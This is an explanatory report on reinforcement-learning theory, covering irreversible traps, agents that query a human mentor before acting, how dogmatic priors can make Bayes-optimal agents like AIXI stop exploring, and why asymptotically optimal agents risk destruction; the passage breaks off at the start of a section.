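# Agents that ask a human mentor before taking possibly irreversible actions

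## Traps, and why trial and error cannot avoid them

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program takes actions, observes what follows, receives a number called the reward, and over time favours the actions that earned more of it. Game-playing programs can learn this way because losing a game does no lasting harm. Outside games, some actions have consequences that nobody can reverse, and a program that learns what an action does only by taking it learns too late to avoid them.

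Researchers have therefore studied learners that may hand a decision to a human, or to some other trusted decision-maker, before acting. Clouse described such a setting in 1997 and called it "ask for help". Some twenty years later, in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, Kosoy (2019) proved what was, to the author's knowledge, the first mathematical guarantee on how much reward the learner gives up. This report calls the trusted decision-maker the mentor and each request to the mentor a query; Kosoy calls them "advisor" and "delegation". A short impossibility argument explains why a learner should need a mentor, but stating it takes some vocabulary.

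### Agent, value and regret

A learner, called the agent, acts in a world called the environment. At each time step t, the agent picks an action a, and the environment returns an observation and a reward r between 0 and 1. The agent's policy π is a rule that turns the history h of everything that has happened so far into an action, or into probabilities over actions. Since the history grows, a single policy can behave quite differently late than early on, and a whole learning algorithm counts as one policy.

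Most of the theory assumes that the environment is a Markov decision process (MDP), in which the next state depends only on the present state s and the action a. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, allow the much broader class of environments whose probabilities a computer could calculate, including ones that change over time. The letter μ stands for the true environment and ν for a world-model, a hypothesis about how the environment responds to actions.

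Later rewards usually count for less. With a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, a reward n steps ahead counts for γⁿ times its face value. The value of a policy in an environment is then

V(π, ν) = (1 − γ) × the expected sum of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The factor 1 − γ keeps the result between 0 and 1, so a reward of 1 on every step has a value of exactly 1. The agent looks further ahead as γ approaches 1, roughly a hundred steps at 0.99 and roughly ten thousand at 0.9999.

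Regret, Reg(π, μ), is the value of a reference policy minus the value of π, both measured from the start. The reference is usually the best policy for μ, though some later work uses the mentor's policy. Many authors drop the discount and add up the rewards over T steps instead. An algorithm then has sublinear regret if its regret grows more slowly than T, so that its average regret per step tends to zero. Leike's thesis *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) follows common usage in calling a class of problems learnable if some algorithm guarantees sublinear regret.

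Sublinear regret is a weaker guarantee than it sounds. If regret grows as the square root of T, an agent may lose a thousand units of reward in a million steps, and the bound doesn't limit how that loss is spread across the steps. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, object that sublinear regret permits arbitrarily many, arbitrarily severe mistakes as long as average regret goes to zero. They instead want the total probability of catastrophe to go to zero.

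Some agents also have explicit beliefs. The prior w(ν) is the probability the agent gives to world-model ν before seeing any evidence. The posterior w(ν | h) is that probability after history h. Bayes' rule computes the posterior by multiplying the prior by the probability of what happened under ν, then rescaling so that the probabilities of all the world-models sum to one.

### What counts as a trap

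A trap is a state that permanently lowers the value the agent can attain. In Kosoy's formulation, once the agent reaches a trap, its regret must grow at least in proportion to time, whatever it does next.

A trap differs from other serious mistakes because its harm is permanent. Suppose an action loses the agent its next hundred rewards, after which everything is as before. For an agent with γ = 0.99 the loss is 63% of the attainable value, but with γ = 0.9999 it is 1%, and it vanishes as γ approaches 1. An action that halves every future reward loses half the value at any γ. Kosoy's formal definition therefore considers the best value still attainable after each action as γ approaches 1, and counts an action as trap-avoiding only if it keeps this limit at its maximum. Destruction is the obvious example of a trap, but so is damage to a robot's arm that permanently lowers the reward it can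 earn from 0.9 to 0.8 per step.

### Two worlds that look the same until it matters

Kosoy's example has two states and two actions. The agent starts in state s₁. In the first world, action a keeps it there with a reward of 1 on every step, while action b moves it permanently to s₂, where the reward is always 0. The second world is the same with a and b exchanged. The agent knows how both worlds work but not which one it is in. *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* (Hutter, 2000) contains an older version, in which the first choice leads to "heaven" or to "hell".

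Let p be the probability that the agent's policy picks b on the first step. The agent has seen nothing yet that could tell the worlds apart, so p is the same number in both. In the first world, b is the fatal choice, and the agent loses the entire attainable value with probability p. In the second world it loses everything with probability 1 − p. The two expected losses add up to 1, so at least one of them is a half or more. A policy that always starts with a has no regret in the first world and a regret of 1 in the second. A coin toss gives a half in each, and no other rule has a smaller worst case. (Kosoy attaches the reward to the state, so the fatal first step itself still pays, and the bound becomes γ/2. For a far-sighted agent this hardly matters.)

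Without discounting, the same reasoning gives an expected loss of T/2 over T steps. Osband and Van Roy (2016), in *Posterior Sampling for Reinforcement Learning Without Episodes*, get this figure from a three-state example in which two actions are equally likely to be the right one. No algorithm does better, even if it is given everything else about the problem.

More computing power or a cleverer way of exploring does not help here, because the agent has no evidence before its first action. A prior affects which action the agent picks but does not remove the risk. An agent that gives the first world a probability of 0.9 will pick a and expect to lose a tenth of the value, but if the second world is the true one, it will lose everything.

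Now suppose the agent can query a mentor who knows which world this is and never enters a trap, and it does so on the first step. In Kosoy's set-up, the mentor's action affects the environment just as the agent's own would, and the agent sees which action the mentor took. If the mentor took a, the agent can rule out the second world, where a is fatal. Its posterior on the first world goes to 1, and from then on it takes a without asking. This one query reduces the regret from at least a half in the worse world to zero in both.

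The result depends entirely on the mentor. A mentor who errs with probability δ brings an expected loss of δ, and one who guesses is no better than a coin toss. The mentor provides knowledge of an action's consequences before anyone has to suffer them, which the environment in this example cannot do. Delegative reinforcement learning extends the example to a bound for larger environments, where the mentor may also act suboptimally.

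### Resets

Most theoretical work assumes the two-worlds problem away, often through episodic learning, which divides time into episodes and starts each one afresh. This assumption holds in a video game or simulator, where someone can restart the program after a crash and the agent loses only one episode.

Baumann, Noorani and colleagues (2026), in *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning*, give an example in which the best choice depends on whether the agent can be reset after a failure. A delivery robot earns 100 points per delivery and loses one point per time step. The direct route takes 10 steps through a crowd, where on each trip there is a 1% chance that someone destroys the robot. The safe route takes 20 steps. The direct route averages about 89 points per trip and the safe one 80, so the direct route is better if each destroyed robot is replaced. With only one robot, the chance of surviving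 a hundred direct trips is 37%, and the safe route has the higher expected total from the 23rd trip on. But if rewards are discounted so that each trip counts for less than about 0.92 times the one before, the direct route has the higher discounted value even with only one robot, and an agent that knows the odds perfectly will still choose it. Leike makes the general point that where recovery is impossible, even the optimal discounted policy can have linear regret, because it gives up reward in the distant future for reward in the near future.

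Some analyses restart the regret calculation in each episode without resetting the environment. They compare the agent with the best it could have done from wherever its earlier behaviour left it. Kosoy observes that an agent can then enter a trap and still show sublinear regret, since in later episodes it is compared only with what is possible from inside the trap. In 2000 Hutter considered a similar measure, which counts a fatal first choice as one wrong decision instead of a loss of T rewards. He thought it in a sense fairer, because one should not blame somebody too much for a choice made with too little information. Such a measure is reasonable for judging the learner's skill, but of little use for deciding whether the learner may operate the machine. Asymptotic optimality also judges an agent from wherever its past behaviour has left it, and Cohen and colleagues prove that, under an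 assumption about the environment, agents with that property end up destroyed or incapacitated.

A person can also do the resetting. *Autonomous Reinforcement Learning* (2021) lets the agent call for a limited amount of human intervention, so that someone can bring a robot back from a state it cannot leave by itself. This works for states that a person can reverse but the robot cannot. The agent gets this help after the mistake, whereas the mentor in the two-worlds example helps before it.

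### Ergodicity

The other usual assumption is that the environment is ergodic, meaning that every state can be reached from every other. In *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, Moldovan and Abbeel (2012) informally describe such an environment as one that eventually forgives any mistake. They complain that authors present the assumption as a harmless technicality although it rarely holds in interesting practical problems.

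Authors differ on what "ergodic" requires. In the stricter textbook definition, which Baumann and colleagues quote, each fixed policy must keep returning to a single group of states, so even a very bad policy cannot get stuck in a separate one. Moldovan and Abbeel, like Cohen and colleagues, require only that some policy leads from any state to any other. Others call this weaker property "communicating"; *Learning in Online MDPs* (2021) adds that the average travel time must be finite. A "weakly communicating" environment may also contain states that the agent eventually leaves for good under every policy. All of these definitions exclude the two-worlds example, because the agent cannot leave s₂.

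An agent that can return to an earlier state may still be unable to make up what it lost. Leike's recoverability condition requires that the value lost by following the worst policy for some time, then switching to the best one, shrinks towards zero as the switch comes later. Under this condition, and with a well-behaved discount, Leike proves that an agent whose value approaches the optimum in expectation has sublinear regret. With a constant γ the condition is severe, because the agent's planning horizon stays the same length and the environment would have to allow faster and faster recovery. Even weakly communicating environments then fail it.

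Kosoy gives a spaceship, surgery and rescue work as counterexamples to both assumptions. A surgeon cannot return the patient to the state before the incision and try another technique. No sequence of actions turns a destroyed spaceship back into an intact one, and even the weaker form of ergodicity requires such a sequence. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) makes the same point about a self-driving car, which cannot make up for a crash however well it drives afterwards.

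Training in a simulator restores both assumptions, and this may be enough if the simulator is faithful. Kosoy's argument therefore explicitly assumes that the simulation does not reflect all the intricacies of the physical world. Plaut and colleagues add that a sufficiently general agent will eventually meet situations that did not arise in any laboratory.

### Why good learners walk into traps

Kosoy points out that algorithms with sublinear regret over sufficiently general classes of environments eventually enter every trap they encounter. An algorithm built for trap-free worlds therefore behaves badly in a dangerous one, in addition to losing its guarantee.

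Comparing two worlds shows why trial and error cannot avoid traps. The first world has no traps. In a state s that the agent keeps visiting, it can take an action b that opens up a richer region worth an extra g of reward per step. The second world is identical except that b leads into a trap. Until the agent first takes b in s, the two worlds produce the same histories with the same probabilities. Let q be the probability that the algorithm never takes b in s during T steps. In the first world, each such run loses about g of reward per step, so the regret is at least roughly q × g × T. If the algorithm has sublinear regret there, q must go to zero as T grows. But q is the same in the second world, so the probability of entering the trap there goes to 1. An algorithm that never takes b avoids the trap but has linear regret in the first world.

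The simplest exploration method, ε-exploration, picks a random action on a small share of steps. If that share is 1% and there are ten actions, one of them fatal, the agent has a one-in-a-thousand chance of taking the fatal action each time it visits the state. Its probability of surviving a thousand visits is 37%, and its probability of surviving five thousand is less than 1%. In an ergodic world, continuing to try every action is useful because, as *Autonomous Reinforcement Learning* notes, a policy that gives every action some probability will visit every state in the limit.

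R-MAX, a well-known algorithm that Moldovan and Abbeel discuss, explores deliberately by planning as if every transition it does not yet know well carried a bonus equal to the highest possible reward. Until the agent has gone over the edge of a cliff, it therefore values the drop as highly as any other transition.

### Knowledge from outside

Kosoy concludes that an agent cannot overcome the problem of traps without prior knowledge about its environment. For any task a person can do, people already have that knowledge, and the difficulty is getting it into the algorithm. Either someone writes it down as a formal specification, or a human takes part while the agent learns. Kosoy prefers the second because much of what people know is complex, partly intuitive and hard to formalise.

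Moldovan and Abbeel took the first route. Their agent starts with a belief, a probability distribution over the possible dynamics. It may use only policies that let it return whenever someone recalls it, which means that a return policy must exist that brings it back to its starting state with at least a chosen probability δ, averaged over the belief. Knowing that some way back exists is not enough. If the return path runs through one place in half of the possible worlds and through another in the other half, the agent does not know which path to take, so setting out is unsafe. Deciding whether any δ-safe policy exists is NP-hard in general, which means no efficient method is known. Their algorithm therefore enforces a stricter condition that it can check quickly, but it explores less than it safely could. In their experiments, which included a Martian terrain, it explored better than the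 classical methods.

The belief has to link the dynamics of different states, so that the agent can learn about an action before trying it. It also has to be roughly right, because the probability δ is calculated under it. If the designers gave almost no weight to the way their helicopter can actually fail, a flight plan may pass the test at 99% and still end in a crash.

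## How a bad prior makes a Bayes-optimal agent inert

Moldovan and Abbeel's agent is only as safe as the belief its designers give it. Hutter's 2000 paper describes AIXI, an agent whose prior includes every environment that a computer could simulate. AIXI updates this prior by Bayes' rule and always takes an action with the highest expected reward.

Theorists use AIXI as a model of an ideal learner, although no computer can carry out its calculations exactly. In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) place "Universal AI" at the far end of the scale of machine intelligence and call it theoretically well understood. One known weakness is that an unlucky prior can make AIXI follow one course of action forever and never find out what the others would have brought.

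### The universal mixture

A Bayes-optimal agent plans with a weighted average of its world-models, called the mixture and written ξ. With the prior w(ν) as the weights, the mixture gives a sequence of observations and rewards the probability

ξ(sequence | actions) = the sum over all ν of w(ν) × ν(sequence | actions)

V(π, ξ), the value of a policy π in the mixture ξ, is the sum of w(ν) × V(π, ν) over all environments ν. After a history h, the posterior w(ν | h) replaces the prior w(ν). The agent follows a policy that is optimal in ξ, as though it knew that ξ was the true environment. AIXI uses a universal mixture, which gives every computable environment a weight above zero.

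The usual universal prior favours simple environments. It sets w(ν) = 2^(−K(ν)), where K(ν) is the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates ν, so ten extra bits cut the weight to about a thousandth. K depends on the programming language, which here means a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run every program. Switching machines changes K by at most a constant, the length of a translator from one to the other.

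The choice of universal machine hardly matters for pure prediction. When a universal prior predicts a computable sequence of bits, the number of errors is at most a multiple of the sequence's complexity, and using a different machine adds only a fixed number of errors. A predictor sees the next bit whether or not it guessed right, whereas an agent sees only what follows from the action it took. Hutter proved that AIXI's estimate of the value of its own policy converges to the true value, but there is no such guarantee for the actions it doesn't try.

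Leike and Hutter (2015) prove several negative results about this gap in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*. Their main tool is a one-line lemma: if ξ is a universal mixture and ρ is any environment in the class, then qξ + q′ρ is also a universal mixture whenever q > 0 and q + q′ ≤ 1. This holds because a universal mixture only has to give every environment some positive weight. A designer can therefore put nearly all of the prior on one world-model and still call the prior universal.

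### The indifference prior

The first bad prior applies to an agent with a finite lifetime, which counts only the rewards from its first m steps. Suppose the agent has two actions. Leike and Hutter modify a universal machine so that the first m bits of every program act as switches, one per step. If the switch for a step is 1, the machine replaces the agent's action with the other one before passing it to the rest of the program.

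The prior treats every setting of the switches as equally likely, so on each step either action has an even chance of counting as the other, and both have the same expected reward. AIXI can't learn from earlier steps which action is better, because each step has its own switch. Every policy is therefore optimal under this prior, and AIXI's behavior depends entirely on how it breaks ties.

The construction is contrived. The altered machine has no program of m bits or fewer, and the result fails if the agent lives longer than the lifetime the machine was built for.

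### The dogmatic prior

The second bad prior does more damage and doesn't require a finite lifetime. Leike and Hutter proved that for any computable policy π, any universal mixture ξ, and any ε > 0, there is a universal mixture ξ′ under which the action π would take is the only optimal one after every history h that is consistent with π and satisfies V(π, ξ | h) > ε.

So someone can pick any policy, however foolish, and write a prior under which AIXI follows that policy as long as AIXI expects it to earn more than a small amount ε. Such a prior is called dogmatic, and building one takes three steps.

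1. Define an environment ν that behaves exactly like ξ as long as the agent follows π. From the agent's first departure onwards, ν returns a blank observation and a reward of 0 on every step, forever. The authors call this hell. Since a program can compute π, ν belongs to the class.

2. Mix the two: ξ′ = ½ν + (ε/2)ξ. By the lemma, ξ′ is a universal mixture.

3. Compare the two kinds of action after a history in which the agent has always followed π. On such a history ν and ξ have made identical predictions, so Bayes' rule has multiplied both weights by the same number, and they still stand at 1 to ε. The posterior is 1/(1+ε) on ν and ε/(1+ε) on ξ. Going on with π is worth V(π, ξ | h) under either of them, which is more than ε by assumption. Any other action is worth 0 under ν and at most 1 under ξ, so at most ε/(1+ε) on average, which is less than ε.

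With ε = 0.05, the agent gives hell a probability of 20/21, about 95%. It therefore values any departure from π at no more than 0.048. If π earns 0.06 per step, the agent will stay with π, even where another action would earn close to 1 per step.

More time does not help. A single departure would probably rule out ν, since ν predicts a reward of 0 with certainty and any other reward would reduce its posterior to zero. But the agent calculates that departing is a mistake, so it never sees the reward that would correct it. Its predictions about the path it does follow keep improving, so it observes nothing surprising that might make it doubt its other predictions. Unlike in Kosoy's two-worlds example, where no evidence existed before the first action, the agent here could get the evidence with one action, but its prior makes that action look worse than staying on the path.

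The theorem stops protecting π only when the agent expects π to earn ε or less, because it then has little to lose.

### Any policy can be AIXI's policy

Leike and Hutter show that for any computable policy π and any ε > 0, there is a universal prior under which AIXI's value differs from that of π by less than ε in every environment, including uncomputable ones. The proof uses discounting. With γ = 0.99, rewards after the first 459 steps make up less than 0.01 of the total, so AIXI comes within 0.01 of π's value by copying π for 459 steps. There are finitely many histories of that length, and the expected reward under the mixture is positive after each of them. The designer can set the dogmatic prior's threshold below the smallest of these values, so that the agent has no reason to deviate from π during those steps.

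The result is exact when the agent's lifetime is finite. For every policy, including those no program can compute, there is a universal prior that makes it the only optimal policy for the whole lifetime.

A dogmatic prior can hold the agent to a policy of doing nothing, which makes it inert, or to a mediocre policy. Suppose AIXI earns 1 for each bit of a sequence it predicts correctly, and the prior holds it to a policy that gets every third bit right. It then averages one third per bit, while coin flips would average one half. On a row of slot machines, a dogmatic prior can keep the agent on any machine with a positive expected payout.

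Leike and Hutter note that the same construction works on Bayesian agents in general, not only on AIXI with its enormous class of environments. It requires that the designer may reweight the prior freely and that the class contains a suitable hell. They name two exceptions. An agent that maximizes only the next reward still succeeds at sequence prediction, because later punishment doesn't affect its choices. The Bayes-optimal policy also approaches the best attainable value if the class contains only ergodic Markov decision processes, which have no permanent hell, and the agent looks further and further ahead as it ages.

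### Giving up without any threat of hell

A Bayes-optimal agent can stop exploring even when its prior is sensible rather than dogmatic, as an example by Cohen and colleagues shows. The agent has two actions. Action 0 always gives a reward of 1/2. Action 1 either gives 0 before some unknown step i and 1 from step i onwards, or gives 0 forever. The agent assigns a prior probability of 1/2 to "forever" and 1/(2(i+1)(i+2)) to each step i = 0, 1, 2, …, so step 0 has probability 1/4. The discount factor is 0.9.

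Always taking action 0 is worth exactly 0.5. Now consider trying action 1 once, on step 0, and keeping to it only if it pays. With probability 1/4 it pays immediately, and the agent earns 1 on every step, a value of 1. With probability 3/4 the agent earns nothing on the first step and 1/2 on every later one, a value of 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. Together that makes

0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.45 = 0.5875

which is more than 0.5, so an agent that never explores is not Bayes-optimal.

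Suppose instead that the agent takes action 1 on step 100 and receives 0. That rules out every world in which action 1 had started to pay by then. All the worlds in which it starts later had a combined prior of 1/204, against 1/2 for "forever". After rescaling, the posterior on "forever" is 102/103. Taking action 0 in the following steps teaches the agent nothing more, so this figure stays where it is. At any later step, another attempt is worth at most

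(102/103) × 0.45 + (1/103) × 1 ≈ 0.455

and this bound already assumes that the attempt succeeds in every world where action 1 ever pays. Since 0.455 is less than 0.5, the agent never tries again, whether the step is 101 or one million.

A single failure can end exploration long before step 100. The agent loses 0.05 of value if an attempt at action 1 fails and gains 0.5 if it succeeds, so an attempt is worthwhile only if its chance of success is above 1 in 11. After a failure at step t, the chance that action 1 will ever succeed is at most 1 in t + 3. A failure at step 9 lowers that chance to at most 1 in 12, which ends exploration for good.

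If action 1 really does start to give reward at step 200, the agent will forever get half the reward it could have had. Its prior contained nothing absurd, but gave this world a probability of only about 1 in 81,000, so the agent accepted the risk.

Orseau had already proved in 2010 that AIXI is not asymptotically optimal. In some computable environments, its value doesn't approach the best attainable from its current situation, even when averaged over time. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) cites a related 2011 theorem by Lattimore and Hutter that covers all deterministic policies, those that never randomise. For any such policy and any ε below 1/4, there is a computable environment in which the policy's value never settles within ε of the best attainable. The theorem doesn't depend on a prior, so a better prior cannot get around it.

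### Defect or caution

Leike and Hutter regard all this as a malfunction. They argue that an agent that discounts the future has too little time to explore. It must start collecting rewards while it still knows little and relies on its prior, so it keeps the prior's biases indefinitely.

Cohen and colleagues take a milder view. Depending on its prior and what it has seen, AIXI may decide that more exploration isn't worth the risk. They write that this "seems like reasonable behavior", given their theorem about what happens to asymptotically optimal agents.

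The disagreement is partly about which prior one has in mind. The agent in the numerical example declines a bet with less than a 1% chance of winning, and most people would decline it too. The dogmatic agent is 95% sure of a punishment for which nobody has any evidence. But the two cases look alike to the agent, because in both its forecasts about its own path come true and it expects to lose by leaving that path. A well-founded fear of a cliff edge and a baseless fear of a harmless button produce the same behaviour, and the agent will collect no data that could tell them apart. Whether its caution is reasonable depends on where its designers got the prior.

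Inaction is only one of the policies a dogmatic prior can impose. By the theorem, a prior can, whether by design or bad luck, hold the agent just as firmly to any other computable policy, including one that wrecks its surroundings while earning a little more than ε. A prior can also err in the other direction and lead the agent into a trap on its first step, as in the two-worlds example. So AIXI is not guaranteed to be safe just because it may stop exploring, although some later designs, the pessimistic agents, deliberately plan with pessimistic world-models.

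### What remains of AIXI's optimality

Hutter had proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Leike and Hutter show that every policy is Pareto optimal. If a rival policy beats a policy π in some environment, the two must at some point choose different actions after the same history. There is an environment that produces this history and then gives reward 1 forever if the agent takes π's action, and 0 forever if it takes any other. This environment is computable even when π is not, because its program has to store only one history and one action. The rival does worse there than π, so it does not dominate π. The argument works for any π, including one that always takes the same action.

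The other main claim about AIXI rests on a measure of intelligence that Legg and Hutter proposed in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). An agent's score is its value in the universal mixture, which is its average performance over all computable environments, with simpler ones weighted more heavily. AIXI has the highest possible score by definition if it uses the same universal machine as the measure. Legg and Hutter wrote that the measure doesn't depend on any subjective criteria, but they conceded that the choice of machine can change the ranking of agents. For simple agents, they found that the ranking was not particularly sensitive to natural choices of machine.

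With a suitable dogmatic prior, AIXI scores arbitrarily close to the minimum on the original measure. AIXI can also score badly with its prior unchanged if the measure changes. If the measure puts a weight of 1 − ε on an environment where AIXI's first action leads to hell and any other first action leads to a reward of 1 forever, AIXI scores at most ε, and every policy that starts differently scores at least 1 − ε. Similarly, for any computable policy, including doing nothing, one can choose a measure on which it comes within ε of the top score. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence, and that no non-trivial optimality result for it remains that is independent of the chosen machine.

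Later authors have also objected to the measure itself. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out that an agent's score depends almost entirely on the few environments that can be described in 100 bits or fewer, although almost all environments need more. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects the appeal to Occam's razor that justifies giving simple environments more weight. Defenders can reply that some weighting is unavoidable and that simplicity is the least arbitrary basis for one. That reply supports a preference for simple worlds in general, but it doesn't justify choosing any particular machine, and the choice of machine determines which worlds count as simple. Work on universal agents has since made more modest claims. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which extends AIXI from rewards to more general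 goals, proves that an optimal policy exists but acknowledges that objective guarantees are difficult to prove for such general agents.

### Proposed repairs

One repair is to find a natural universal machine and rule out the perverse ones. Müller tried this in 2010 by looking for a stable way to weight machines by how easily they simulate one another, and found that none exists. Another is to accept only machines with short translators to and from some reference machine. Leike and Hutter calculated these lengths for their own constructions. The indifference prior does badly on this test because its machine needs m extra bits to run the reference machine, where m is the agent's whole lifetime. The dogmatic machine needs only about log₂(1/ε) extra bits, which is 5 bits for ε = 0.05. In the other direction, the translator has to contain a description of π, which is short if π is as simple as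 "do nothing". The test therefore tends to accept the simplest dogmatic machines, and it leaves open who chooses the reference machine.

The other family of repairs makes the agent explore more than is optimal by its own calculation. The best-known method is Thompson sampling, in which the agent repeatedly draws a world-model from its posterior and acts on it for a while. Kim and Lee's agent, AIQI, is the most recent example. Earlier universal agents all maintain explicit world-models, whereas AIQI learns to predict how much reward will follow each action. It usually takes the action with the highest prediction, but with a fixed probability τ it takes a random one.

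Kim and Lee prove that, for any ε above zero, AIQI can be configured so that its value eventually stays within ε of the best attainable. They assume a form of realizability, namely that AIQI's hypotheses include the correct predictor, which itself depends on how AIQI behaves. AIQI's random actions overcome a dogmatic prior because the agent eventually tries whatever it wrongly fears. As with ε-exploration, though, if a fatal action is always available, AIQI will eventually take it, and the guarantee will still hold afterwards.

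Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, found that the problem can get worse for a more realistic kind of agent. Unlike AIXI, which treats itself as outside the world it predicts, their agents treat themselves as part of that world and predict their own actions along with everything else. Such an agent may believe that merely departing from its usual policy is strong evidence that it lives in a universe with low rewards. This gives it a reason not to depart, even if it sees no way the action itself could cause harm.

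The paper also proves a general version for several agents that act in one environment. For any environment and any deterministic policies, there are beliefs under which each agent's policy is its best response and nothing that happens contradicts those beliefs. A Bayesian agent places some value on information, since learning more may bring higher rewards later, but the paper notes that this is often not enough to overcome a dogmatic belief in catastrophe. It suggests adapting Thompson sampling to its agents, but acknowledges that this kind of exploration often leads to unsafe behaviour and could incapacitate the agent. It lists exploration that is both safe and strong enough to break a dogma as an open problem.

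## Why asymptotically optimal agents end up destroyed or incapacitated

An agent that explores more than a Bayes-optimal one can escape a bad prior and be asymptotically optimal, meaning that in any environment of a given class, its value approaches the best value attainable from its present position. A few known agents have some form of this property in the class of all computable environments. In 2020 Cohen and colleagues proved that, under one assumption about the available rewards, such an agent ends up destroyed or incapacitated with probability 1.

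### Strong and weak optimality

Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, defined two versions of the property. Let V*(μ | h) be the value of the best policy for environment μ after history h, and V(π, μ | h) the value of the agent's own policy π after the same history. The gap between them is

gap(h) = V*(μ | h) − V(π, μ | h)

A policy is strongly asymptotically optimal if this gap tends to zero with probability 1 in every environment of the class. It is weakly asymptotically optimal if the average of the gap over the first t steps tends to zero as t grows.

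A slot machine with two arms, one that pays out two thirds of the time and one that pays out one third, shows the difference between strong and weak asymptotic optimality. Under the strong version, the probability that the agent pulls the better arm must tend to 1. Under the weak version, only the share of pulls that go to the better arm must tend to 1. An agent that pulls the worse arm only on steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on is weakly optimal but not strongly optimal. A weakly optimal agent can make infinitely many bad mistakes, as long as the fraction of time they take up tends to 0.

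Both versions compare the agent with the best policy from the history h onwards, and h includes whatever damage the agent has already done. Suppose the agent enters a state that it cannot leave and where every reward is 0. The best policy from there also earns 0, so the gap is zero. Lattimore and Hutter noted that an agent that deliberately walked into such a "hell" would count as optimal, and thought that the problem seemed unavoidable for learning in non-ergodic environments. *Abstractions of General Reinforcement Learning* (2021) adds that the guarantee covers only the histories the learner produces. An agent that knew the environment from the start might have produced quite different histories, on which the learner's policy would do very badly.

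So the definition allows an agent to be destroyed. The 2020 theorem shows that the exploration needed to satisfy the definition leads to the agent's destruction.

### How such agents explore

Lattimore and Hutter proved that a policy that never randomises cannot be strongly optimal if the discount function is computable. Their proof uses two actions, "up" and "down". In the first environment, "up" always gives a reward of 1/2 and "down" gives 0, so a strongly optimal policy must stop making long runs of "down" after some step T. The second environment is the same, except that a long enough run of "down" after step T unlocks a reward of 1 for every further "down". With γ = 0.99, a run of about 29 steps is long enough. The policy never makes such a run, so it gets the same observations and rewards in both environments. Its value in the second environment stays at 1/2 or less, although at least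 3/4 is attainable.

An agent can avoid this problem by randomising. If it explores with probability 1/t at step t, the loss from exploring shrinks to zero, but the agent still explores infinitely often because the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit.

Thompson sampling draws a world-model at random from the posterior. The agent follows the best policy for that world-model over one effective horizon, which is long enough to contain nearly all of the discount weight, and then draws again. The posterior probability of the true environment never falls to zero, so the agent keeps drawing it and keeps learning how much reward its best policy earns. If another world-model predicts more reward, the agent eventually draws that one too, follows its best policy and finds that the prediction was false.

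In *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (2016), Leike, Lattimore and colleagues proved that the expected gap of Thompson sampling tends to zero in every environment of a countable class that contains the true one. They call this optimality in mean. Neither this nor weak optimality implies the other. They left open whether Thompson sampling is also weakly optimal, though Cohen and colleagues list it as such.

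Leike and colleagues showed that this agent is not strongly asymptotically optimal, using an example similar to the one in which a Bayes-optimal agent gives up after a failed attempt. A safe action pays 1/2 on every step. Taking the other action twice in a row pays nothing, unless a path to a better state has opened at some unknown step. Each failed attempt rules out the worlds in which the path had already opened, but not those in which it opens later. The agent eventually samples one of the remaining worlds and tries again, and this repeats forever. Halfway through each attempt, its value is at least (γ − γ²)/2 below the best attainable, which is 0.045 for γ = 0.9, so the gap does not converge to zero.

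A second example shows how much reward Thompson sampling can give up in search of a small improvement. Arm 1 of a slot machine pays 1 − ε, one unknown arm among n others pays 1, and the rest pay 0. For small ε, the Bayes-optimal agent always pulls arm 1. With n = 100 and ε = 0.001, it loses 0.1 over a hundred steps compared with always pulling the best arm. Thompson sampling tries about fifty worthless arms before it finds the best one, and loses about 50.

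BayesExp, which Lattimore and Hutter introduced, explores for information. It measures the information gained from an observation by how far the posterior moves:

gain = the sum over all ν of w(ν | after) × log( w(ν | after) / w(ν | before) )

BayesExp carries out the most informative burst of exploration it can find whenever the information it expects to gain exceeds a threshold, which falls over time. If the prior has finite entropy, a measure of its total uncertainty, BayesExp can gain only a finite amount of information, so the bursts become rarer. BayesExp is weakly optimal as long as its horizon grows more slowly than time.

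Inq, short for Inquisitive Reinforcement Learner, is the only one of the three with the strong guarantee. In *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2019), Inq considers "expeditions" of every length m. An expedition is the m-step course of action from which Inq expects to gain the most information. At each step, Inq decides again whether to continue, and it takes the next step with a probability equal to the smaller of 1/(m²(m+1)) and a constant times the expected gain. For a three-step expedition, this probability is at most 1/36 per step, so the chance of completing it is at most 1 in 46,656. The probabilities are deliberately low because Inq's value would plummet repeatedly if it always completed long expeditions.

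The proof that Inq is strongly optimal also relies on there being only a finite amount of information to gain. This makes the probability of exploring tend to zero, which can only happen if the expected information gain from expeditions of every length does too. Eventually, Inq predicts the results of any m-step course of action almost correctly and can choose the best one. This works if its horizon stays bounded, as it does with a constant γ, because some fixed m then covers nearly all of the discounted reward.

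These methods also behave differently in simulation. Aslanides (2016), in *AIXIJS*, ran Thompson sampling fifty times on a 10 × 10 grid with one cell that dispensed rewards, and the agent never found the cell within fifty steps. On a 20 × 20 grid without traps, Cohen and colleagues found in the Inq paper that Inq and BayesExp did about equally well, and that Inq beat Thompson sampling. They attribute this to Thompson sampling often drawing a world in which the reward is too far away to plan for, and then moving at random. Inq and BayesExp head for cells they have not visited, which would take them into traps if the grid had any.

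### An untried plan might lead to heaven

The argument that these agents end up destroyed or incapacitated starts from the requirement that they be asymptotically optimal in every computable environment. Their designers therefore rule out none of these environments in advance.

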